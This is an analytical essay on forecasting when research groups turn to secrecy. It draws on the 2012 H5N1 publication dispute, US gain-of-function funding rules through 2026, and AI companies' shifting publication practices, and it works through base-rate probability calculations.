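On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They did not promise to withhold any results, but *Science* and *Nature* delayed the two papers.

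The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Its 22 participants, some from countries where H5N1 was circulating, read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security. They agreed that redacting sensitive details from these papers was "not viable". They preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and a plan to explain the research to the public.

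The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

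Neither group had switched to secrecy. The episode delayed Fouchier's paper by about six months, counting from the board's first announcement, and Kawaoka's by less.

### Why redaction failed

The board's original advice depended on a system for giving the details only to people who needed them, and no such system existed. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chairman had explained that it did not mean to keep the details from those people. But somebody would have had to decide who they were, check them, send them the details and make sure they told nobody else. The WHO meeting could not say which organisation would do this or who would be liable for a leak. In March, NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) still called for such a system and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

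Export law was one of these obstacles. American export rules generally exempt research results that authors publish openly. If authors share the details only with chosen recipients, the exemption may not apply, and they may need a licence to send the details abroad. This affected a virus study more than most, because many of the laboratories that could use the results were in Asia and the Middle East.

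The Dutch government went further and required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send even his revised paper to *Science*. It granted the licence in April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling two years later.

It was also too late to keep the work to a small group. Fouchier had announced his result at an influenza conference before the board's review, and the full drafts had gone to editors, peer reviewers, officials and the board. Participants at the WHO meeting thought skilled scientists could work out any redacted parts, because both research teams had used familiar methods. Redaction would therefore have stopped the least skilled readers, who were the least likely to be able to repeat the experiments.

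Public-health laboratories, however, wanted the details so they could check samples from infected birds and people for signs that the natural virus was changing in the same way. Countries where the virus circulated also had a claim to them, because both groups had worked with samples from a WHO network through which countries share viruses. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's members had agreed that countries supplying viruses should share in the benefits. The board worried in March that the United States would damage this cooperation if it withheld useful results from those countries.

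The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper doubted that the benefits would come soon. They argued that existing monitoring could not detect a dangerous strain in real time. They also argued that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so concentrating on the changes seen in a laboratory could distract from more important ones.

The majority changed its mind partly because there was no system for sharing the details and partly because it had lowered its estimate of the risk. If the board had still thought in March, as it had in December, that full publication would do more harm than good, it should have preferred to keep the details from everyone. But Fouchier and Kawaoka had supplied new data and clarifications, and the majority concluded that the modified viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority drew the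 opposite conclusion from Fouchier's data. Part of the evidence came from a classified security briefing, so outsiders can't fully judge who was right.

Redaction can work in easier cases. In 2013, researchers in California reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, a very powerful poison, and withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin. The sequence became public after tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. The researchers chose to withhold the sequence themselves, did so before other laboratories had it, and had a clear condition for releasing it, none of which was true of the H5N1 papers.

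### How control moved from papers to funding

The board concluded that institutions should identify dangerous research before anyone did the experiments, rather than wait for a finished manuscript. It had proposed a general review system in 2007, but successive administrations gave no official response for more than four years, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The government released a policy on 29 March 2012, the first day of the meeting at which the board approved the two papers.

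The new policy applied to federally funded research. An agency had to look closely at a project if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and could produce one of seven effects, such as making the pathogen easier to spread (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). If the agency could not reduce the risk enough, it could refuse to fund the work.

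In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, added a stricter review for some H5N1 experiments. Officials above the funding agency had to approve each project. Among other conditions, the virus had to be one that could arise naturally, there had to be no safer way to answer the same question, and the researchers had to expect to share their results widely.

The next restriction followed laboratory accidents. In 2014 American government laboratories reported shipping live anthrax by mistake, finding forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminating a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that even leading laboratories made serious mistakes. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread between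 mammals.

The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review framework. The framework covered experiments likely to make a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Over the next seven years, the department reviewed only four projects under it. It approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous part of another and rejected one.

That number may be too low. Epstein cites a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Even so, much of the relevant research may never have reached the reviewers. A review of grant applications depends on applicants and agencies recognising which projects need it.

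The Covid-19 pandemic then made gain-of-function research a political issue. The origin of the virus remains disputed, and critics accused NIH of paying for dangerous experiments in Wuhan, where the pandemic began. In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy, to take effect a year later. It dropped the requirement that an enhanced virus be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein considers a serious omission. Without it, researchers could more easily justify making a virus that nature was unlikely to produce.

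On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order that paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for this research. In 2025 the government paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial").

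### The rules at the end of 2026

The new policy arrived more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for seven kinds of gain-of-function research if they could seriously harm society. It covers all pathogens, where earlier rules had used lists or concentrated on those that could cause a pandemic. Research that might fall under the ban needs several checks:

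1. The lead researcher decides whether the project could produce one of the banned outcomes, and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the banned outcome.
3. A single national review body examines the plan, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency.
4. If the agency pays for the project, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year.

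The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declared harmless. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

Some scientists who want stronger oversight dislike the policy's vague wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, in comments 虎嗅网 reported secondhand. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were too broad and would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

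The projects paused in 2025 were to stay paused until the review body existed and agencies had explained how they would apply the policy, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies had 120 days to do this, until 17 November, though another passage of the policy gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH does not appear to have lifted the pause by early December.

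The policy's provisions on publication are much weaker. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous experiments. But it lets agencies make funding conditional on precautions such as warning a journal before submitting a paper, and it directs institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. An agency could use these provisions to delay or limit publication without asking a board to review the finished paper.

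### What the H5N1 dispute suggests for forecasting

The two papers were published in full within months, although in January 2012 the most obvious forecast was that their details would be withheld. A unanimous board had recommended withholding them, the government had agreed, and the journals were waiting to publish. A forecast of new limits on the experiments would have been right, and those limits lasted much longer than the secrecy.

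| Measure | Expected length or deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding details of the two papers | No end date | Full publication after 4 to 6 months |
| Researchers' pause, January 2012 | 60 days | About a year |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Until a new policy | More than 3 years for the health department |
| New policy ordered in May 2025 | 120 days | More than 14 months |

An important reason for the difference is that a finished paper already has authors who want to publish it, readers who want to use it and copies in several places. A proposed experiment still needs money and a laboratory, so a funder can stop it by refusing to pay. Limits on experiments also reduce the danger of accidents, which redacting a paper does not.

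The evidence for this pattern is thin because the H5N1 dispute is a single case. The restrictions of 2014 and 2025 followed accidents and a pandemic, so alarm about a paper was at most an indirect cause. Counting public disputes would also miss any dangerous paper that researchers quietly dropped before anyone complained. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a public dispute over a finished paper is weak evidence that its contents will stay secret.

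By contrast, wartime research on nuclear fission expanded while papers about it stopped appearing. The American government wanted a bomb, so it had reason to support the work and hide the results. With H5N1, officials wanted the public-health benefits but feared the modified viruses. Secret research is therefore more likely than a ban when the government wants the result for itself. In 2026, the NSA reportedly combined both approaches by asking AI companies to pause cryptography research and confine further work to a small team.

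### Could funding rules reach AI companies?

The American rules on virus research work mainly because so many laboratories depend on federal money. Epstein points out that the executive branch can't extend them to privately funded research without authority from Congress. Congress could have granted that authority in a 2022 law on pandemic preparedness, but limited the law to federally funded projects. The 2026 policy acknowledges the same gap and leaves private research to a working group, which will consider new regulations or laws.

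Frontier AI developers, which are mostly privately funded, fall into this gap. The policy does not cover most of their work even when it involves biology. It does not ban purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless foreign people or institutions on a government list are involved. The rules apply when someone seeks federal money to make or modify such an agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, for AI itself, the White House will only convene a group to monitor developments.

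The policy gives the government some influence over private research, because an institution that takes federal money for life sciences must also report its potentially dangerous projects that have other funding, and it can lose its grants if it breaks the reporting rules. The government could add similar conditions to its contracts with AI companies, but their effect would depend on how much each company needed the contracts. A university that gets half its research budget from the government could hardly afford to lose that money, but an AI company that gets 2 per cent of its revenue from federal contracts might give them up to protect a more valuable product.

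Funding rules could therefore affect the wrong researchers. University AI groups that depend on grants would have to comply, even though they publish much of their work. Companies that already withhold their methods could continue as before. If restrictions pushed risky projects from universities into companies, outsiders would probably learn less about those projects.

Deciding which AI projects needed approval would also be hard. The virus rules require experts to predict what an experiment might produce, and some virologists object that nobody can know this in advance. AI developers have a similar problem, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it. A rule could instead use something measurable beforehand, such as the amount of computing used in training, but this would cover many harmless models and miss a small model trained for a dangerous purpose.

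To control privately funded AI research as firmly as it controls virus research, the US government would probably need a law that covers companies whether or not they take public money. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to such a bill, or to new conditions in large federal contracts, than to another restriction on research grants.

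## Whether the switch can be forecast

A single case can badly mislead a forecaster, as the H5N1 papers show. Forecasters do better when they take a starting probability from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and then adjust it for what they know about one developer. For AI secrecy, this method is fairly useful for estimating how likely a company is to withhold more of some kind of research, but much less reliable for predicting when that will happen and exactly what the company will withhold.

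### Comparing switches with cases that stayed open

Finding what predicts a switch to secrecy requires comparing developers that stopped publishing with developers that continued. If both groups had equally valuable research, for example, then the value of the research doesn't help predict the switch, even if every developer that stopped publishing had valuable research. The most useful comparisons are cases in which a developer seemed likely to stop publishing but didn't.

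Recombinant DNA is the best-known example. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions that matched the risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

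Scientists restricted their experiments but continued to publish. They mainly feared accidents, which withholding a paper would not have prevented, and many laboratories could already do the work. Stanford and the University of California also patented the basic method and licensed it to hundreds of companies, so they earned money from a published technique.

The table compares recombinant DNA with nine other cases. The value of a lead means its value to the people who decided whether to publish.

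| Case | Value of a lead | Capable rivals | Ease of rediscovery | Danger | Government interest | Means of withholding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fission papers, 1940 | High | Few | Medium | Predicted | Growing | One main journal and a committee | Switch |
| OpenAI's training methods, 2023 | High | Few | Medium | Mostly predicted | Low | Company control | Switch |
| Google's generative AI papers, 2023–25 | High | Few | Medium | Mostly predicted | Low | Company review | Delays, perhaps a switch |
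| Weights of Meta's best models, 2025–26 | Medium | Several | High | Mostly predicted | Low | Company control | Closed, then a partial reversal |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Low | Many | High | Predicted | Medium | None for papers | Stayed open |
| University cryptography, 1977–81 | Low | Many | High | Disputed | High | Voluntary review | Stayed open |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Low | Several | High | Predicted | Low | Company control | Full release after nine months |
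| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Low | Several | High | Partly shown in ferrets | High | No working system | Full publication after four to six months |
| DeepSeek's methods and weights, 2025–26 | Low | Several | High | Mostly predicted | High, partly in favour of openness | Company control | Stayed open |
| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | High, mainly for governments | Few | Unknown | Shown to officials | High | Company control and NSA requests | Withheld, too early to classify |

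In the clearest switches to secrecy, the people who controlled publication had a valuable lead to protect and a practical way to withhold their work. Neither was enough alone. OpenAI could have kept GPT-2 secret permanently but had little to gain from it. The NSA wanted to keep cryptography secret in the 1970s but did not control the researchers. Meta fits this pattern least well, because it had no clear lead when it began to close its models.

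Danger alone is a poor predictor of secrecy. The H5N1 researchers had made modified viruses that spread between ferrets, and their papers appeared in full, whereas American physicists stopped publishing on fission before anyone had built a reactor. Government interest is also weak evidence unless officials have some power over the authors. The number of rivals and the ease of rediscovery both matter, but they overlap, since a result is easier to rediscover when more groups are looking for it. A forecaster who treated them as independent evidence would be too confident.

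The comparison leaves out organisations that kept their discoveries secret from the beginning, because they never switched. GCHQ is one example, and quantitative trading firms (which use mathematics to trade shares) are another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *Lock Down the Labs*, one of his 2024 *Situational Awareness* essays, that these firms keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. They show that commercial secrecy can last, but not how often open organisations adopt it.

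### From a count to a probability

The historical cases help to identify which conditions matter, but a forecaster needs a record of AI developers to estimate how often they switch. Suppose someone tracks eight developers for an average of 60 months each, counting only the months in which they still publish a certain kind of research. That makes 480 developer-months. If three of the developers switch, the monthly switching rate is:

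r = 3 ÷ 480 = 0.00625

These numbers are invented, because nobody has a complete count. The chance that a developer gets through one month without switching is 1 − r, and the chance that it gets through t months is that number multiplied by itself t times. So:

chance of a switch within t months = 1 − (1 − r)^t

At a monthly rate of 0.625 per cent, the chance that a developer switches within 12 months is 1 − 0.99375¹², or about 7 per cent. Within three years it is about 20 per cent, which is slightly less than 36 times the monthly rate because a developer that has already switched can't do so again.

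Three switches are too few for a precise estimate. If switches happen independently and at a constant rate, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance that a developer switches within a year runs from about 1.5 to 20 per cent. A forecaster can say that a typical developer is unlikely to switch in the next year, but not whether the chance is closer to 2 or 20 per cent.

A forecaster can then adjust for what is known about the particular developer. Suppose a warning sign, such as managers telling staff to check with them before submitting papers, appears in 60 per cent of the years before a switch and in 15 per cent of other years. Out of 1,000 developer-years, about 72 would end in a switch, and the sign would appear in about 43 of them. It would also appear in about 139 of the other 928. A switch would therefore follow in 43 of the 182 years with the sign, or about 24 per cent.

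Even after a fairly strong warning sign, the developer would probably keep publishing for at least another year. Without the sign, the chance of it stopping within a year would fall to about 3.5 per cent.

A second sign of the same strength would raise the estimate from 24 to about 56 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. Two newspaper reports about one internal memo count as one sign. The forecaster also needs to know how often a sign appears at companies that keep publishing, which is hard to estimate because journalists rarely report that a company has left its publication rules unchanged.

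### How the definition changes the answer

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a switch. A strict definition might require two years without a publication on a subject, while a looser one might also count long embargoes and papers with the important details removed. The table applies three definitions to the same imaginary record.

| Definition of a switch | Switches in 480 months | Chance within a year | Chance after the warning sign |
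|---|---|---|---|
| Two years without any paper on the subject | 1 | 2.5% | 9% |
| Main methods withheld for two model releases in a row | 3 | 7% | 24% |
| Any lasting restriction, including long embargoes | 8 | 18% | 47% |

Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still give forecasts of 9 and 47 per cent. Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds similar but requires companies to put the machines to use, the median is 2116.

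Meta's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change will last. In 2025 and 2026 it kept some of its main models closed. But in August 2026 it released a family of small open models called Muse Glimmer and said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. If Meta does so and keeps opening its best models, its closed period was a pause rather than a switch. If Meta was one of the three switches in the example, removing it would lower the one-year estimate from 7 to about 5 per cent.

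### Why developers' decisions are connected

The formula treats each developer separately, but the same event can affect several at once. In February 2023 Google told its researchers to hold back papers, and in March OpenAI published its GPT-4 report without the methods. ChatGPT's success had made research on language models more valuable to both. Counting the two decisions as independent would overstate how much evidence the record provides.

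Suppose there are four developers, each with a 7.2 per cent chance of switching in a given year. If their decisions were independent, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one switched and only a 0.14 per cent chance that three or more did.

Suppose that a shock, such as a new market or a government request, occurs in one year in ten. Each developer has a 45 per cent chance of switching in that year and a 3 per cent chance in any other. Each developer's average annual chance is still 7.2 per cent. But the chance that at least one switches falls to 19 per cent, and the chance that three or more do rises to 2.4 per cent, about 17 times as high as before. Outsiders would lose far more if most developers closed at once, and multiplying separate forecasts together would understate the chance of that.

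One developer's secrecy can also make openness more attractive to another. If most of the strongest models are closed, a company that releases its weights stands out. Nolan thinks Meta hoped to benefit from this in August 2026, after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### What was visible a year before the main AI changes

OpenAI's switch to secrecy in March 2023 was partly foreseeable. A year earlier, outsiders knew that the company sold access to GPT-3, had not released its weights and had taken a large investment from Microsoft. But in March 2022 OpenAI also published a detailed paper on training models to follow instructions, a method it used for ChatGPT eight months later. A forecaster at the time could reasonably have given the switch a probability of perhaps 20 to 30 per cent.

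Google's first restrictions would have surprised a forecaster. In April 2022, ten months earlier, the company published the size, architecture and training data of PaLM, then its largest language model, which gave little reason to raise the forecast above the starting probability. ChatGPT's release gave at most about three months' warning.

The six-month embargo at Google DeepMind, reported in April 2025, was much easier to anticipate. By April 2024, Google had been holding back some papers for over a year, and Albergotti had reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their work secret. A forecaster could have expected further restrictions but would have had to guess how long the embargo would last and which subjects it would cover.

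Meta's public statements were misleading. In July 2024 Zuckerberg was still arguing that openness was good for the company. A year later he said Meta would have to be careful about what it released (Fortune, 2025), which was a real warning that it would close some models. But a year after that, Meta was promising to open its best model.

The two changes that outsiders could best anticipate came at companies that had already withheld something similar. Earlier withholding therefore seems a better sign of a coming switch than a general statement about caution. But it also produces false alarms, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and then released it. Observers also repeatedly predicted that Chinese developers would close their models, but the open releases continued.

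The strongest signs that a company will stop publishing its research tend to arrive last. An employee's account of a new publication rule is good evidence, but the company has usually adopted the rule by the time the account appears. A product that suddenly becomes profitable is an earlier but weaker sign.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI was right that it would publish less and partly right about what it would still share, since the GPT-4 report withheld the methods but came with a long system card. But OpenAI gave no date, and the report appeared almost five years after the Charter. The Charter also didn't list competition as a reason to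 publish less, though Sutskever called it the main reason in 2023. And because OpenAI was predicting its own behaviour, its success is weak evidence of how well outsiders can forecast.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances. He forecast that unpublished methods would soon put a few American laboratories far ahead of other countries and of open models. He estimated that better methods make training about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a competitor cut off from two years of progress would need about ten times as much computing power to keep up, and one cut off from four years about 100 times as much.

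Aschenbrenner was right that companies had become secretive, but secrecy has held open models back less than he expected. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) puts the open models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max about three to six months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, and grades as wrong his prediction that open models would fade. One commenter replied that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the closed companies' lead. The scorecard's author accepted part of this but kept the grade, and promised to reconsider if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models.

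*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 the company releases its model Agent-1 because competitors have caught up with its older public model. In January 2027 it decides not to release the next model, Agent-2. It says the model is too dangerous, but it also wants to use it for its own AI research. Only the immediate team, company leaders, security staff, a few dozen officials and Chinese spies inside the company know what Agent-2 can do. By April 2027 OpenBrain also plans to keep Agent-3 in-house.

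Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, nine months before the scenario's date. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) calls this a match, which is too generous, because Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to the model for cyber defence and published a system card describing its abilities. FutureSearch's forecasters had also contributed to the scenario's timeline forecasts, so they were not entirely independent judges.

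*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures, the group behind the scenario, finds that measurable AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Anthropic nevertheless restricted a model earlier than OpenBrain did in the scenario. OpenBrain withheld its model because the model could do AI research, whereas Anthropic was worried about hacking. A forecaster who watched only for the ability to do AI research would have missed Anthropic's restriction.

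Some forecasters expected more openness. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* discusses a 2025 prediction that a major AI laboratory would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the American government. The prediction would count as a clear success if a laboratory released, or committed to releasing, a model at or near the frontier and justified this in terms of national competitiveness. Meta's August 2026 announcement seems to meet most of this test. Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of American open models and urged Washington to remove obstacles to them, but it is debatable whether Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was close enough to the frontier. The commitment was also to release weights, which a company can do without explaining how it trained the model.

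The most specific warning came from cryptography. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, predicted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break today's encryption with a quantum computer. He compared this to 1940, when two physicists in Britain calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and sent the answer only to the military.

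In a later post, *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson described a Google team that had begun to withhold details, announcing such a result through a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of convincing people that a claim is true without revealing how to do it. A group at Caltech still published openly, estimating that about 25,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) might be enough, compared with millions a year earlier.

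| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Right | No date | Largely right: fewer methods, continued safety reporting |
| *Situational Awareness* | Wrong so far about open models | Gap expected within a few years | Secrecy was real but did less than expected |
| *AI 2027* | Right about restricted access | Nine months too late | Wrong about who would know |
| State of AI | Right, if Meta carries out its plan | Within a year | Weights only |
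| Aaronson | Right for one team | No date | Did not foresee a proof without the details |

The direction of change was the easiest part to forecast, but this record makes it look easier than it is, partly because people tend to remember predictions that came true. Anyone who always predicted more secrecy would have been right about OpenAI and Google but wrong about DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Meta's announcement in August 2026.

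Timing is harder to forecast, partly because it may depend on when models gain certain abilities. According to FutureSearch, during 2025 two *AI 2027* authors pushed back their estimates of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. In early 2026, they moved those estimates about 18 months earlier. A forecast that tied secrecy to that ability would have shifted both times.

The form that secrecy will take is the hardest part to forecast, because a company can withhold information in so many ways. A forecaster can reduce this problem by asking about a single observable item, such as whether the company will disclose in its next model's system card how much computing it used in training.

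### Forecasting questions with a settled answer

Few public forecasting questions have asked directly about publication. One on the prediction market Manifold, *Will FAIR's research on LLMs still be open through 2024?*, concerned language-model research at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. It resolved yes. It would have resolved no on strong evidence that Meta had suppressed papers on language models or had built a closed model that outsiders could not reproduce. A model counted as reproducible if a paper gave enough detail to write working code for it.

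These rules are unusually careful, but the question resolved as open unless there was evidence of secrecy, so a perfectly hidden paper would have counted as openness. Only 15 people traded, so the market is also weak evidence of what informed people expected. The answer was soon out of date, because Zuckerberg issued his warning seven months after the question's period ended.

Product releases and research publication need separate forecasts. In December 2022, Metaculus' *Will Google or DeepMind release a public interface* (2022) asked whether either would open a large language model to the public before April 2023. The 107 forecasters gave this a 51 per cent chance, and Google did so in March. A month earlier, Google had told its researchers to hold back papers. Pressure from the same competitor led to both decisions.

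Another Metaculus question, from jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, was about pauses before 2025 caused by the discovery of dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence that such pauses almost never happen, because the question covered only three companies for 15 months, or 45 developer-months. Even if each company had a 55 per cent chance of pausing in any year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no pauses in that time. By November 2026 Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its protection against misuse.

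### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Researchers at AI companies may notice changes before outsiders do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had left them. The interviewers asked whether companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to use such models internally, four expected public deployment and six gave mixed answers.

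The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. In twelve interviews, participants mentioned the danger of helping competitors. In ten, they mentioned the limited supply of computing power, since a company can't use the same chips for customers and for its own research. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. In six interviews, participants mentioned security or the risk that others would copy the model's abilities.

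On the other side, financial pressure to sell came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder argued that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because laboratories have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. Government intervention, for example to require access for officials, came up in seven interviews. In three, interviewees doubted that companies could keep such an advantage for long, given leaks, spying and independent discovery.

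The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. They used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the answers into categories. The paper's summary gives a different figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. This question is broader than whether a company will keep one particular model internal, which may explain the difference.

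None of these answers came with a date, so nobody can score them exactly. The mixed view looks closest to the situation in late 2026, when, according to Mills's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI sold strong models while keeping more powerful ones internal. The interviews were about models, not papers, although the wish to protect a research lead applies to both.

### Limits of the method

Hindsight may have influenced the comparison of past cases. Someone who knows that OpenAI stopped publishing its methods will find it easy to call its lead valuable. Suppose a factor is unrelated to secrecy, and five of nine cases have a clear yes-or-no code for it. The chance that those five match the outcomes is 1 in 32, and if they do, a coder who can settle the other four either way can make all nine match. With six such factors, the chance that at least one appears to predict every case is about 17 per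 cent. A better test would be to have people who don't know the outcomes code the cases from descriptions, but this is difficult with events as famous as the atomic bomb.

Outsiders also miss some switches. If they detect only 60 per cent, the three switches in the example imply that five occurred, and the one-year estimate rises from 7 to about 12 per cent. Data for the most recent months are the least reliable, because a gap in publication may not yet be long enough to notice. Secrecy may therefore have increased lately even if the record shows few recent switches.

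Few of these forecasts have been tested, and Sarma and colleagues find that in AI forecasting generally, too few predictions have been settled to show whose probabilities are trustworthy. Publishing more questions about specific disclosures would help, since many of those questions would be settled within a year. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. A company that expects its competitors to stop publishing may stop first, and one that reads predictions of its own secrecy may publish more to protect its reputation.

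The most serious difficulty is that the causes of a switch change over time. Suppose all three switches in the example happened in the second half of the record, after language models became profitable. The rate for that half would be 3 in 240, which gives a 14 per cent chance of a switch within a year instead of 7 per cent. But splitting the record leaves even less evidence for each period, and a new cause could soon make the later half out of date too.

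The government's relationship with Anthropic changed within months. FutureSearch recounts that in February 2026 the defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A judge blocked the label. By the autumn Anthropic was consulting the government about its encryption findings and, according to Reuters' sources, had paused research at the NSA's request. A forecaster who assumed in February that the two sides would not cooperate would have missed the main new cause of secrecy that year.

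Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way events might develop. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether Anthropic will publish a technical account of any of the encryption weaknesses before 1 January 2028, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the government will impose binding rules on this research. The forecaster gives publication a 5 per cent chance if the government imposes the rules and a 35 per cent chance if it doesn't. The overall forecast is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.35, or 23 per cent. If the government then drops the idea, the forecast rises to 35 per cent. Separate probabilities also let other people see whether they disagree with the forecaster about the government or about Anthropic.

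## What secrecy does to safety research and outside access

Secrecy can make AI less safe when a company withholds its safety research or stops outsiders from studying its models. Either can happen without the other. Anthropic, for example, published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to the model. A company that releases its model weights lets anyone study the model, even if it publishes no safety research.

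### What staff say about unpublished safety work

Most of the evidence that companies keep safety research internal comes from current and former staff. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects several accounts. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that many people there worked on safety, but that the company had not published most of their work and should do more to release it. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity. A former policy researcher said approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, cited limits on publishing as one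 of his reasons for leaving in 2024.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed. He said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but added that he might be better than most colleagues at ignoring pressure. A former member of the technical staff said that OpenAI's Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. The team worked on controlling future AI until the company disbanded it in 2024.

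French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because they were describing different work. French-Owen saw more effort going into practical problems, such as hate speech, self-harm and users seeking help with biological weapons, than into existential risk. A company could publish most of its existential-risk papers and still keep most of its safety work internal.

A prominent Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers there were "generally very free to publish things" and that they weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

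These accounts come from a few people, some of them anonymous. They are good evidence that some safety work stays internal, but they don't show how much, or whether the unpublished work is important.

### The DeepMind paper on ChatGPT

The most specific allegation is that Google DeepMind blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. The Financial Times quoted a current employee making this claim in its April 2025 article on the laboratory's embargo.

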